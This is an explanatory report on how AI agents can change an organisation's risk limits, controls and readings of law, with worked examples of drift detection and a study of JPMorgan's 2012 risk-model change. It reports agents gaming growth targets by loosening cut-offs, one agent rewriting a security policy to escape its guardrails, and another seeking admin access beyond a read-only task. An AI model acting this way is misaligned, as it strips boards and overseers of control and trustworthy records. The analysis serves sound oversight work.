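# Risks when AI systems change an organisation's risk appetite, control standards and reading of regulation

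## Who sets an organisation's risk limits and rules, and how AI systems come to change them

Large organisations write down how much risk they will take, how their internal checks must work and what they understand the law to require. A bank does this for loans and trades, a hospital for drugs, an online shop for refunds. Staff follow these rules, and software applies them as numbers and conditions. People have made most of the changes to these rules. AI systems can now change them too, sometimes with permission and sometimes as a side effect of other work. An organisation can then end up operating under rules that nobody in charge chose.

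Finance has the most settled vocabulary for this. Much of it comes from *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), published by the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities and issues non-binding guidance that it expects supervisors to use. Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that an organisation's board has decided to accept in pursuit of its aims. A risk limit is a number that puts the appetite into practice, such as a maximum exposure to one borrower or a maximum expected default rate. Two other terms apply well beyond finance. A control standard is a written requirement for how a check must work, such as who approves a payment or how many files an inspector samples. A regulatory interpretation is an organisation's working answer to what a law or rule requires of it.

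### From the board's statement to a number in software

Calder Loans, an invented company, makes personal loans of up to £25,000 without collateral. Its board states that in an ordinary year it will accept losing up to 4% of the money it lends, for the sake of growth. This is the company's risk appetite, and it is well below its risk capacity, the FSB's term for the most the company could lose without failing.

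Staff know that a borrower who defaults leaves about two thirds of the loan unpaid, so losses of 4% correspond to a default rate of 6%. Calder therefore adopts a risk limit that the expected default rate on each month's new loans must not exceed 6%. Because an average can't be applied to a single applicant, the analysts use a statistical model that estimates each applicant's chance of default. They calculate that if the software rejects everyone above 12%, the average among the rest will be a little under 6%. The 12% cutoff goes into a configuration file, and it is the only one of the three percentages that is applied directly to customers.

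Calder's control standards include a rule that a second employee must approve any loan above £15,000, and another that staff must check the payslips behind 5% of approved applications. Its regulatory interpretations include one about affordability. Suppose the law requires a lender to assess whether a borrower can afford the repayments but doesn't list the documents needed. Calder's compliance department has decided that three months of bank statements are enough, and this rule also ends up in software, which blocks any loan without them.

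According to the FSB, the board approves the statement of risk appetite, which the chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer help to draft. These three officers then set and approve the limits for each business line, and the chief risk officer, who runs the risk department, monitors the limits independently. The FSB observes that boards which approve the statement tend to understand it better than boards which only "note" it, and it wants supervisors to check the minutes for signs that a board approved the statement without scrutiny. At Calder, the chief risk officer also approves control standards, and the head of legal and compliance signs off readings of the law. Internal audit owns none of these rules but tests whether people follow them.

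A sensible board would not want to vote on the 12. Calder's analysts have delegated authority, which is permission to make certain changes within stated bounds without asking again. They may move the number between 11 and 13, provided the 6% limit holds. Higher-level limits also change, and a well-run firm will sometimes need to change them. The FSB accepts that a business line may need a larger limit to take up an opportunity, and that the firm can make room by, for example, reducing risk in another line, with approval from senior management or the board as appropriate.

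The arrangement does prevent the people who take the risks from also setting the limits. Calder's head of sales gains from every loan made this quarter, while the losses appear a year or two later, possibly after she has left. If she could edit the configuration file, she would probably raise the cut-off in every slow month, each time for a plausible reason. The FSB therefore requires business line leaders to report breaches promptly and not to interfere with the risk department's independent duties, and it advises boards to tie pay to staying within the risk appetite.

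An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks in several steps, using software tools, with limited human involvement. If Calder gives an agent a target for loan growth, the agent is in the same position as the head of sales. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft released for comment in June, lists "reward hacking" among the causes of agents' errors, in which the system finds a shortcut that raises its score without achieving what people wanted. If the agent can change the cut-off, raising it is the shortest way to more loans, and the agent could do so without a bonus or any bad intention.

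### Breaking a limit and changing it

Suppose a loan officer at Calder breaks the limit by overriding the software and lending to an applicant whose predicted chance of default is 15%. An exception report reaches the risk department the next morning, and somebody asks him why he did it. If the breach is serious enough to endanger the company, the chief risk officer takes it to the chief executive and the board. Internal audit later checks that staff identified the breach and passed it on. All of these steps depend on comparing what people did with what the limit allowed.

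Suppose instead that the cut-off in the configuration file changes from 12 to 16. The same applicant gets the same loan, but the exception report is now empty. An auditor checks fifty files against the cut-off in force and accurately reports that all fifty loans comply. If anything, the record looks cleaner than before, because loan officers no longer need to override the cut-off.

Someone might still notice the change if the configuration file has a change log and they compare it with the approvals on record. A change at one level can also show up as a breach of the limit above it. For example, with the cut-off at 16, the expected default rate on new loans might climb to 7%, and the risk department would see a breach of the 6% limit. This works only while the higher limit stays the same and the people who measure against it do not rely on whatever was changed.

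Control standards and regulatory interpretations often have no overall limit above them. If a lender's payslip checks drop from 5% of files to 1%, no total goes out of range. The lender finds less fraud, which looks like an improvement on a monthly chart.

### How an AI system changes a setting

A setting can change in four ways: an AI system with direct access changes it, a model is recalibrated, old answers are reused, or people approve recommendations without reading them.

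The simplest way for an AI system to change an organisation's limits and rules is through direct access. Calder gives an agent permission to edit the configuration file or the policy folder because part of its job requires it. The FSB warns that agents can modify their own objectives in response to their surroundings, and can depart from a firm's risk appetite without staff knowing or being able to step in quickly. The final version of its guidance, issued in October and quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), adds that what agents do and can do may change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. An access right that was harmless when Calder granted it may not remain harmless. Agents also seek more access than the job requires. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside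 that AI company in which an employee asked its coding agent, Claude Code, to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but an automated check stopped it.

The most striking public account of an agent rewriting a rule has few details. George Kurtz, founder and chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, gave it at the RSAC security conference in San Francisco, where he delivered a keynote on 24 March 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026), a company gave an agent its security policy, and the agent soon rewrote the policy so that the guardrails no longer blocked it. This would be a clear example of a control standard changing through direct access, but the article covers it in one sentence and does not name the company, and no public incident report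 has surfaced. It is unclear whether the "policy" was a document or a set of enforced settings, whether the new version took effect, and who noticed the change.

Kurtz also has an interest in the matter. The conference listing, RSAC's *The Crash Test is Over* (2026), advertised his talk as revealing "three critical failures happening now" along with a framework for deploying agents safely, and in September CrowdStrike (2026) launched a product that monitors AI agents and stops them. The story may well be true, but it is a vendor's anecdote, so it can illustrate the worry without helping us judge how often such failures happen.

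Recalibration is harder to see, because nobody edits a rule. Calder re-estimates its default model every month from recent repayments. After a good year, the new version rates almost everyone as safer, and an applicant who would have scored 15% now scores 11%. Calder therefore accepts applicants it would previously have refused, even though the approved cut-off is still 12%. If the new scores are too low, the 6% limit on the expected default rate won't expose the mistake, because Calder calculates that rate from the same model's predictions. Only actual defaults would reveal it, many months later. The new scores may also be right, since borrowers do become safer in some years and an updated model should reflect that. This is why data teams tend to treat retraining as maintenance rather than a change of policy.

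A lender that uses a supplier's model may not know that the model has changed. The FSB notes that suppliers sometimes replace a product's underlying model without adequate notice.

An agent's past answers can also become rules. Many agents have a memory, a store of records from past tasks that they consult in later ones. Suppose Calder's staff ask an agent policy questions, and in March a manager allows a returning customer to submit two months of bank statements instead of three. The agent records the exchange. In April, another branch asks what the requirement is, and the agent retrieves the March record and answers two months. The compliance department has not changed the written policy, but the interpretation used in practice has changed. The FSB is concerned about attackers who plant false records in an agent's memory to shift its behaviour over time, but ordinary attempts to be helpful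 could also shift it, as in this example.

### Approval without reading

When an AI system recommends a change, a person formally keeps the decision. The FSB describes an unnamed large international bank that built an agent to find new patterns of fraud and propose rules to detect them. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it goes live, and the agent helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period a year earlier. This is a relatively good arrangement, but the case study does not include how often the analysts reject a proposal. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the proposals are excellent or that the analysts have stopped reading them, and the number of approvals would not show which.

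Approval counts as review only if the person has the information, time and authority to say no. The best measurements of what happens in practice come from programming. Claude Code used to ask users by default to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests, but that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the commands are presumably harmless.

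The company ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked on coding tasks in a mock environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers caught the command 143 times (13.6%). The detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

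There are reasons to discount this. Anthropic published the numbers to support its decision to replace the requests by default with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working on code that was not theirs and had nothing to lose. A credit officer who will have to explain the losses should do better than 13.6%, hopefully much better. The decline over a session is more worrying because it comes from repetition, and an agent that proposes rules all day will create the same repetition.

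Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents for approval, against 3% of single commands. Some of that gap must come from plans offering more to disagree with. It still suggests that people can review an AI system's proposals when these arrive rarely and in one readable piece, so presenting them that way could be a partial remedy. A proposal to move Calder's cut-off from 12 to 16 has a fair chance of being read if it arrives on its own page with a reason attached, but very little chance as line 140 in a batch of routine updates.

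Tired reviewers also change the rules themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking for approval. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers practically as broad. At some point, 62% of users had switched approval requests off or clicked "don't ask again". People click "don't ask again" to get back to work quickly, but doing so changes the control standard for every later command as well as approving the current one.

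The automated check is not a complete answer either, since by Anthropic's counts it let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, of which the humans caught six. Anthropic also keeps adjusting the model that does the checking. It strengthened the model after a test by the safety company Apollo Research, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This improved the check, but it also meant that one supplier changed a control standard for a great many customers at once.

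### What can go wrong for the organisation

Whatever the route, the damage to an organisation takes a handful of forms. Calder can illustrate them all.

- The board loses a decision that belongs to it. An agent with a growth target raises the cut-off to 16, and the directors discover their new risk appetite in next year's loss figures.
- Nobody is accountable. When a regulator asks who cut the payslip check from 5% to 1%, the analyst blames the agent, the supplier blames the configuration, and the manager finds her own name on a batch of two hundred approvals.
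- The audit misleads. Auditors report perfect compliance with the 16% cut-off, and the board takes this as evidence that lending is under control.
- The company breaks the law. An agent's answers settle on one month of bank statements as sufficient proof of affordability, and Calder makes nine thousand loans on that basis before a court disagrees.
- Every unit makes the same error at once. A credit officer who misreads a policy spoils her own files, whereas an agent that serves forty branches spoils the files of all forty on the same morning.
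- Every firm with the same supplier makes the same error. Six lenders rent one scoring model, an update makes it more generous, and their losses arrive together in the next recession.

Managers bypassed boards and confused auditors long before AI. AI systems differ most in scale. Forty credit officers at a company would misread a rule in different ways, some too strictly and some too laxly, so their errors would partly cancel out, whereas one model's errors all lean in the same direction. The FSB makes a similar point about whole markets, warning that when firms rely on common models and data, their behaviour becomes correlated, which could worsen a crisis.

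### How widely financial firms use agents

Agents are already common in finance, though mostly at an early stage. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of respondents from the financial sector reported active use of agents, made up of 23% that were scaling up or transforming their business with them and 29% that were running pilots (TechCentral, 2026, carrying a Reuters report from June). Surveys of AI in general give far higher numbers. PYMNTS found that 95% of large financial firms had widely deployed or embedded newer AI tools in their data and technology processes, but that figure covers a lot of software that doesn't plan or change anything.

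Major banks increasingly use AI agents in fraud detection and payments, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, and Reuters also reports their use in customer service and back-office tasks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) says banks are more cautious about core financial decisions, and in June it saw little evidence of generative AI trading entirely by itself. The FSB strengthened the passages on agents in its final guidance, issued on 15 October, partly because interest is growing, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. It now wants firms to define in advance when an agent must seek human approval.

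None of these figures measures how many agents can alter an organisation's risk limits, control standards or reading of the law. At least one large institution, the bank with the fraud rules, lets an agent draft most of a rulebook, which people sign at the end. It is not known how many others do this, or how many no longer require a person to sign.

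## How small changes to a limit add up

Drift is the gradual movement of a limit, standard or interpretation away from what the organisation approved. A reviewer who looks at one step at a time can reasonably approve every step and end up with a limit that nobody would have accepted in one go. The four examples below use Calder Loans, the fictional lender from the previous section. All of them could happen without an AI system, but drift becomes more likely when software can propose changes every week with almost no effort.

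### Repetition

Suppose Calder launches a cheaper loan for safer borrowers and rejects anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 5%. An AI agent manages this cut-off and raises it by 1% of its current value each week. The first change is small, from 5% to 5.05%. After n weeks, the cut-off is 5% × 1.01ⁿ.

| Week | Cut-off | Change that week | Total change since approval |
|---|---|---|---|
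| 1 | 5.05% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 9 | 5.47% | 1% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 5.52% | 1% | 10.5% |
| 26 | 6.48% | 1% | 29.5% |
| 52 | 8.39% | 1% | 67.8% |

Calder has a per-step cap, which limits how far one change may move a setting. Any single change above 5% goes to the chief risk officer for review. The agent's changes are only 1% each, so she never hears about them. A cumulative cap limits how far all changes together may move a setting from its last approved value. With a cumulative cap of 10%, the agent could continue through week 9, but the change in week 10 would need her signature.

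To get the same protection by shrinking the per-step cap, Calder would have to lower it to 0.18%. That would keep a year of weekly changes within 10%, but it would block practically every useful adjustment. The existing 5% cap permits far more than this agent used, since 52 changes of 5% would take the cut-off from 5% to 63%. A minimum wait between changes helps, but not enough, because twelve monthly changes of 5% still compound to an 80% increase. Per-step caps are still worth having because they stop typing errors and sudden jumps. Aave, a lending protocol that a later section examines, caps what its automated risk agents may change.

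A cumulative cap works only if the person who approves each reset reviews it carefully. Each approval restarts the count from the new value, so if the chief risk officer signs requests without reading them, four approvals in a year would let the cut-off rise by 46%.

### Multiplication

Calder lends £100 million a year and loses 3% of it, below the 4% that its board accepts. Monthly checks flag most failing loans early enough for the finance department to set money aside, but they miss 20% of the losses. The missed losses are £100 million × 3% × 20%, or £600,000.

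Over the next year, three figures each rise by 10%: loan volume to £110 million, the loss rate to 3.3% and, under a lighter sampling rule, the share of losses that the checks miss to 22%. The missed losses are then £110 million × 3.3% × 22%, or about £799,000, up 33% from £600,000.

Adding the three increases would have given 30%, so compounding contributes only three percentage points here. It matters more when the changes are large: three increases of 50% multiply the missed losses by 3.4. The bigger problem at Calder is that the sales department watches volume, the risk department watches the loss rate and internal audit watches the sampling. Each sees a 10% change and considers it tolerable. If Calder set a limit on missed losses in pounds, it would catch the combined effect.

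### A moving reference

Loan officers at Calder sometimes override the software and lend to people it rejected. An alert fires when the value of these loans in one month is more than 20% above the average of the previous three months.

Exceptions are £1 million in January and grow by 5% a month, to £1.05 million in February, £1.103 million in March and £1.158 million in April. April is about 10% above the January to March average of £1.051 million. Every later month is also about 10% above the average of the three months before it, because the average grows as fast as the exceptions do. By the following January exceptions have risen 80%, to £1.8 million, and the alert has not gone off. Growth of 9.6% a month would not set it off either, and would triple exceptions in a year.

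An alert that compared each month with the first January would fire in May. But Calder used a moving average because a company whose whole business is growing would constantly set off a fixed alert, and staff would soon ask for a new starting point. Measuring exceptions as a share of all lending would reduce that problem.

An organisation faces the same choice of reference when it replaces a model with a newer version. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies software that updates itself after approval. It defines an update as acceptable if it improves at least one measure of accuracy and worsens the others by no more than a set margin. One simple policy compares each update with the first approved version, and another compares it with the version currently in use.

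For example, a scanner might correctly identify 87% of sick patients and 89% of healthy ones, and an update might be acceptable if it improves at least one figure and lowers neither by more than two points. If each update is compared with the current version, one that scores 85% and 89.1% is acceptable, and so is a second that scores 85.1% and 87.1%. Together they make the scanner 1.9 points worse on both measures, and ten updates in this pattern would leave it at 77.5% and 79.5%. Comparing each update with the first approved version would rule out the second one, but it would also allow a much-improved scanner to lose all its gains later.

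Test errors add to the problem. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad update, a manufacturer that submits twenty bad ones has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, accuracy regularly declined little by little under simple policies that did not control errors across the series of tests. Policies that did control them limited this decline without blocking many good updates. The simulations assumed a constant patient population, however, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that guarantees of such error control depend on data that do not change over time.

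### Uneven correction

Calder's agent now proposes 100 changes to a cut-off over a year, 50 that loosen it by 1% and 50 that tighten it by 1%. If all of them stood, the cut-off would end only about 0.5% tighter than it began.

Some applicants who are refused loans complain, and so do the branch managers who lose the business, but people who get loans don't. Calder reverses 15 of the 50 tightenings after complaints and none of the 50 loosenings. The cut-off therefore ends about 16% looser, at 1.01⁵⁰ × 0.99³⁵ = 1.157 times its original value.

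An auditor examining the agent would find its proposals perfectly balanced. She might also find each of the 15 reversals defensible, since a customer had a fair grievance. The bias arises because a wrongly refused applicant complains that week, whereas a bad loan takes a year or more to show up as a loss. To spot the pattern, Calder would need to count reversals of loosenings and tightenings separately, and probably few organisations do.

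### When small changes do not add up

Small changes can also be harmless. If Calder's weekly changes of 1% went up or down at random, most of them would cancel out. After 52 weeks the cut-off would typically be about 7% away from its starting point, compared with 68% if every change went up. This assumes the changes are independent, which is doubtful when one model makes all the decisions.

A fixed anchor also prevents compounding. If the agent must calculate each week's cut-off from the approved 5% instead of from last week's value, a 1% upward bias produces 5.05% every week. A partial anchor limits the drift. If the agent starts from last week's value but the software removes a tenth of the existing gap each week, the same bias levels off at about 10% above the approved value.

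A hard cap on the total change to a limit restricts how far the limit can drift, whatever the cause, as long as software enforces the cap and the agent cannot edit it. The cap does not correct bias in the individual changes, so the limit may still drift as far as the cap allows and stay there.

### Comparison with the last approved value

The easiest way to detect drift is to store the approved value where the agent cannot change it and subtract it from the current value. A stored number has no measurement error, so an alert always means that the setting has moved, though the movement may not reflect any bias in the agent. With random weekly changes of 1%, a cumulative cap of 10% in either direction would stop Calder in roughly three years out of ten, even if the agent had no bias.

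The comparison fails if the setting stays the same while its effect changes, as happens when Calder recalibrates its default model. To detect this, Calder could run a fixed set of 1,000 old applications through the current software every month. If the approved version accepted 620 of them and today's version accepts 700, the standard has loosened, even if the configuration file is unchanged. The old applications will gradually become less like new ones, so staff would have to replace them occasionally and review each replacement as carefully as a change to the limit.

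### Cumulative-sum tests and false alarms

Many measures worth monitoring are noisy. Calder usually accepts 60% of applicants each week, give or take a couple of points, so if the rate rises to 62% and stays there, no single week looks unusual.

A cumulative-sum test (often shortened to CUSUM) looks for this kind of shift. The basic method, as iTeh Standards' *Control charts* describes it, is to subtract a target from each observation and add up the differences. In the common version for detecting a rise, the running total after each observation is:

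S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

Here z is the distance of the new observation from the target, in standard deviations (a measure of ordinary variation). The allowance k stops small random movements from accumulating, and the running total S never falls below zero. An alarm sounds when S passes a chosen level h. If the standard deviation is two points, Calder's move from 60% to 62% is one standard deviation. With k set at 0.5, each week then adds 0.5 to S on average, so S takes about ten weeks to reach an h of 5.

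JMP Community, the user forum for a statistics program, lists the average number of samples before an alarm for this test and for an ordinary chart that checks each point separately. In the first row, all the alarms are false.

| Size of shift, in standard deviations | Single-point chart | Cumulative-sum test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
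| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative test is much faster for small shifts and a little slower for very large ones, so it makes sense to run both. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to detect. No other test with the same rate of false alarms detects a shift of that size faster on average. Lowering h also speeds up detection but causes more false alarms.

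At a rate of one false alarm in 465 samples, a single figure checked weekly produces one every nine years. If Calder watches 200 figures, it gets one about every two weeks. Somebody has to investigate each one, and after a dozen false alarms that person will probably investigate less carefully.

The actual rate of false alarms may be higher than the table suggests. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) discusses this problem for a test that compares how often a system blocks different groups of customers. Repeat customers and daily cycles make the observations depend on each other, which produces extra false alarms. Testing several groups at once adds more. With five groups and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. Dividing the error rate by five corrects for the number of groups, but the stricter test misses more real differences.

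The paper also gives a made-up credit example with 500 applications. The share of minority applicants that the system blocks rises steadily from 12% to 38%, while the share for everyone else stays at 12%, and every individual decision passes its checks. An ordinary statistical test would detect the gap at about application 408. The paper's monitoring system tracks the gap continuously and steps in at application 300, when the gap passes a preset target. But by the paper's figures, a gap of that size would appear by chance about 15% of the time. The monitoring system steps in 108 applications earlier partly because it acts on weaker evidence, and the example doesn't show how often it would step in needlessly.

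The target in a cumulative-sum test must also stay at the approved level. If software re-estimates the target from recent data, it will drift with the data, as Calder's three-month average did.

### Research on AI agents

Several recent papers argue that checking an agent's actions one at a time can miss drift. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose software that scores each planned action for the probability that it breaks a rule, given what the agent has already done in that task. They list drift as an open problem because an agent's behaviour can shift over many tasks while each step scores too low to trigger a response. They suggest tracking the scores across repeated tasks, but this requires a baseline and a decision about how much change matters.

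Kaptein and colleagues propose something close to a cumulative cap for a whole organisation. Management sets a budget for the expected number of rule-breaking tasks at any moment, and the software adds up the probabilities of a violation across all the organisation's agents. With a budget of 0.1, a thousand simultaneous tasks may each carry a 0.01% chance of a violation. If that chance rises to 0.02%, no individual task looks alarming, but the total is twice the budget. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, and Kaptein and colleagues admit that nobody yet has the data to calibrate them. The paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and it illustrates the proposal with a product from Kyvvu, the company where two of the three authors work.

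*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the subject of risk limits. Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked in model risk management at the bank Barclays, warn that a risk management agent "might incrementally relax oversight thresholds in response to market pressures", but they don't describe a case of this happening. Their system compares an agent's behaviour with a baseline for the same goal, so that a deliberate change of task doesn't set off an alarm. It detected 99.8% of violations of all kinds in 1,033 scenarios. However, a language model wrote the scenarios and the logs, and a model from the same family graded the results. Wang and colleagues accept that the system must still be tested in live use. It also adjusts its alarm thresholds to past variation and sometimes adopts new baselines, so gradual changes could shift its reference point and go undetected unless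 somebody reviews those adjustments.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) provides the most detailed numbers, from a simulation of 847 multi-agent workflows. Rath used the first 20 interactions of each workflow as a baseline and tracked a stability score built from twelve measures, such as which tools the agents used and how often they agreed. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. The score fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 later, which suggests that drift causes further drift. Rath's plausible explanation is that agents read their own earlier outputs, so a small error becomes a precedent. Reminding the agents of examples from the baseline period, a form of anchoring, cut the simulated drift by about 70%.

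All of these results come from a simulation that Rath built, with synthetic labels for what counted as correct. The acceleration may therefore reflect his assumptions more than the behaviour of real agents, and the models he imitated are now old. Later papers have been less careful about this. Kaptein and colleagues write that Rath demonstrated "measurable degradation", and Marín and Chaudhary list the simulation under observed data. Someone who saw the claim in all three papers could easily think that three groups had found drift, when the claim rests on Rath's simulation alone.

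Marín and Chaudhary's main remedy is to let software tighten limits automatically but require a human to loosen them. This would have stopped Calder's agent at its first step, and no attacker could trick the software into loosening its own limits. However, limits could still drift towards being too tight. If the agent tightened the 5% cut-off by 1% of its current value each week, the cut-off would reach about 3% after a year, and Calder would be turning away many good borrowers. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that people must correct this drift, but they give no measured results for the remedy.

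There is less evidence from agents in operation. Marín and Chaudhary cite a two-week test by Shapira and colleagues, in which autonomous agents worked in a live laboratory while people tried to make them fail. They report that one failure was a loop lasting nine days and that in another an agent disclosed 124 email records. These failures are serious, but they are mostly responses to attacks or plain malfunctions, and they do not show a risk limit gradually rising. Other researchers have measured drift in agents that learn from their own past cases, and a later section on customer service covers those experiments.

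## JPMorgan's change to its risk measure in 2012

In January 2012 a unit of the US bank JPMorgan Chase exceeded a risk limit. Within two weeks the bank had adopted a new way of measuring risk that halved the unit's reported figure, and the unit went on to lose about $6.2 billion. AI played no part, and people made every decision, partly with spreadsheets. Few changes to a risk measure have been examined so closely, as investigators later read the emails of the people involved and questioned many of them.

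Most of the detail comes from a January 2013 report by a task force of JPMorgan's own managers and from *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, which the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published that March. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called the task force's work an inside job and noted that its conclusions about the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched those Dimon had already reached about himself. The task force is more believable on the technical failures, which embarrassed the bank, than on how much blame Dimon deserved.

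JPMorgan's measure was value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. If a portfolio would have lost more than $2 million on five of the last 100 trading days, its one-day VaR at 95% confidence is $2 million. The worst of those five losses could have been $3 million or $300 million without changing that figure.

### From the January breach to the loss

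JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank described this portfolio as a hedge against losses elsewhere. In late 2011, senior managers told the CIO to reduce the assets that counted towards the bank's capital requirements. Selling the derivatives would have been expensive, so the traders bought others that were meant to offset them. The portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

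In mid-January, the CIO's VaR limit was $95 million and the limit for the whole bank was $125 million. The growing portfolio pushed the CIO over its limit, and the bank exceeded its own limit for four days in a row.

On 23 January, Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved an increase in the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. This was an open change to the limit, with named approvers and an end date. The managers who asked for it also said that a better VaR model was coming and would lower the CIO's figure.

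The bank's Model Review Group, which checks models before use, formally approved the new model on 30 January, and the bank applied it to figures from 27 January. For 27 January, the old model put the CIO's VaR at $132 million and the new one put it at $66 million. The lower figure ended the breach without the CIO selling anything to end it.

The new model ran on a chain of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data from one to the next. The task force later found an error in a formula that measured how much a rate had moved. The formula should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct calculation gives 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, while the spreadsheet's gives 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the error halved every movement. The task force concluded that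 the error probably made prices look half as volatile as they were and lowered the VaR, but could not establish when it was introduced.

The drop from $132 million to $66 million came from both the mistake in the formula and the new model's different method, which its supporters believed was more accurate. The reports do not separate the two effects. The CIO had wanted a lower figure before anyone knew of the mistake.

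VaR was one of several risk measures the bank used, and the others still showed warning signs. One of them, CS01, measured how much the portfolio would lose if the extra interest investors demand for credit risk rose by 0.01 percentage points. The CIO was already over its CS01 limit in January and exceeded it by more than 1,000% in April. Its staff considered the measure misleading and planned to replace it. Another calculation, which the bank ran for capital purposes, put the possible loss over a very bad year at about $6.3 billion. In early March Peter Weiland, the CIO's senior market risk manager, wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The eventual loss was within about $100 million of the $6.3 billion estimate. The match must be partly luck, because the calculation estimated the loss in an extreme year and was not a forecast for 2012.

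The CIO breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times from January through April, by the Senate subcommittee's count.

The way the CIO valued its derivatives also changed. It had usually valued them near the midpoint between dealers' buying and selling prices, but as losses grew, the traders began to choose more favourable prices within that range. Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going* reports the Senate finding that managers pressured traders into understating losses by some $660 million over several months. Any warning level based on reported losses was then being compared with a figure that was too low.

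On 10 May 2012 JPMorgan announced that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the start of April. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, the accompanying quarterly report described the bank's disclosure controls as effective. The bank also went back to the old VaR model. In July it lowered its reported first-quarter profit and withdrew its statement that the controls were effective. Losses kept growing as the bank tried to get out of the positions, eventually reaching about $6.2 billion. JPMorgan later agreed to pay US and UK authorities $920 million.

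### A constant limit with a different meaning

The CIO's limit was $95 million before and after the bank adopted the new model. The board had not voted to take more risk, and the increase in the bank-wide limit was meant to last only about a week. A director comparing the written limits at the start of January with those in February would have found nothing to worry about.

| CIO's value at risk | Old model | New model | CIO's limit |
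|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2012 | $132 million | $66 million | $95 million |
| Average, January to March 2012 | $129 million | $67 million | $95 million |

On 27 January, the CIO was 39% above its limit according to the old model and 31% below it according to the new one, with the same positions. If the new model always gave half the old figure, a $95 million limit under the new model would permit as much risk as a $190 million limit under the old one. Dimon would presumably have asked a lot of questions if he had received a request to double the CIO's limit to $190 million.

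The first section distinguished breaking a limit from changing it, and JPMorgan did both within a fortnight. The breach led to an email to the chief executive and a decision he had to sign. The change to the measure had a larger effect, but the bank treated it as a technical improvement.

This doesn't prove that the new model caused the loss. Managers let the other breaches continue for months, so they might have waived a VaR breach as well. But unlike the other measures, VaR fed into a bank-wide limit that reached the chief executive, and JPMorgan published it every quarter. Under the old model, the CIO would have needed another temporary limit increase in February, and probably another in March. Each would have given someone a chance to ask why the portfolio was growing.

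### Who could have objected

Dimon and Hogan could have refused the temporary increase and told the CIO to cut its positions. But the increase was small and would last about a week, by which time they had been promised a solution. Hogan had only just become chief risk officer. Their approval was reasonable if the new model was sound, but someone else was responsible for judging whether it was.

JPMorgan's Model Review Group was supposed to check the new value-at-risk (VaR) model. Its reviewers knew that the spreadsheets depended on manual work, but they approved the model on the understanding that the Chief Investment Office (CIO) would automate the process. The CIO did not do so. The reviewers also accepted limited testing against past results. JPMorgan's task force found that the CIO had pressed for a quick decision, which may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws. The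 analyst who built the model had never built a VaR model, and he had asked for more support than he got.

A VaR that falls by half overnight should attract attention. However, the CIO had said in advance that it would fall, and the bank had told its regulator to expect a 44% reduction, so the low figure looked like confirmation that the project had worked. Few people check a result they hoped for as carefully as an unwelcome one, and the error had moved VaR in the direction everybody wanted.

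The CIO's own risk managers saw the other breaches as they happened and reported them, but didn't make the traders reduce the portfolio. The task force concluded that the CIO's risk department lacked the staff and structure for a portfolio this complex. JPMorgan Chase had already admitted in a July 2012 presentation, *CIO Task Force Update*, that the CIO's judgment and its reporting of problems to senior managers were poor, and that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio's growing complexity.

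One objection came from Bruno Iksil, the trader whom the press nicknamed the London Whale because of the size of his positions. At the end of January, he warned his manager that the positions had become frightening and suggested that the CIO stop adding to them. His superiors wanted to defend the portfolio, and the CIO kept buying.

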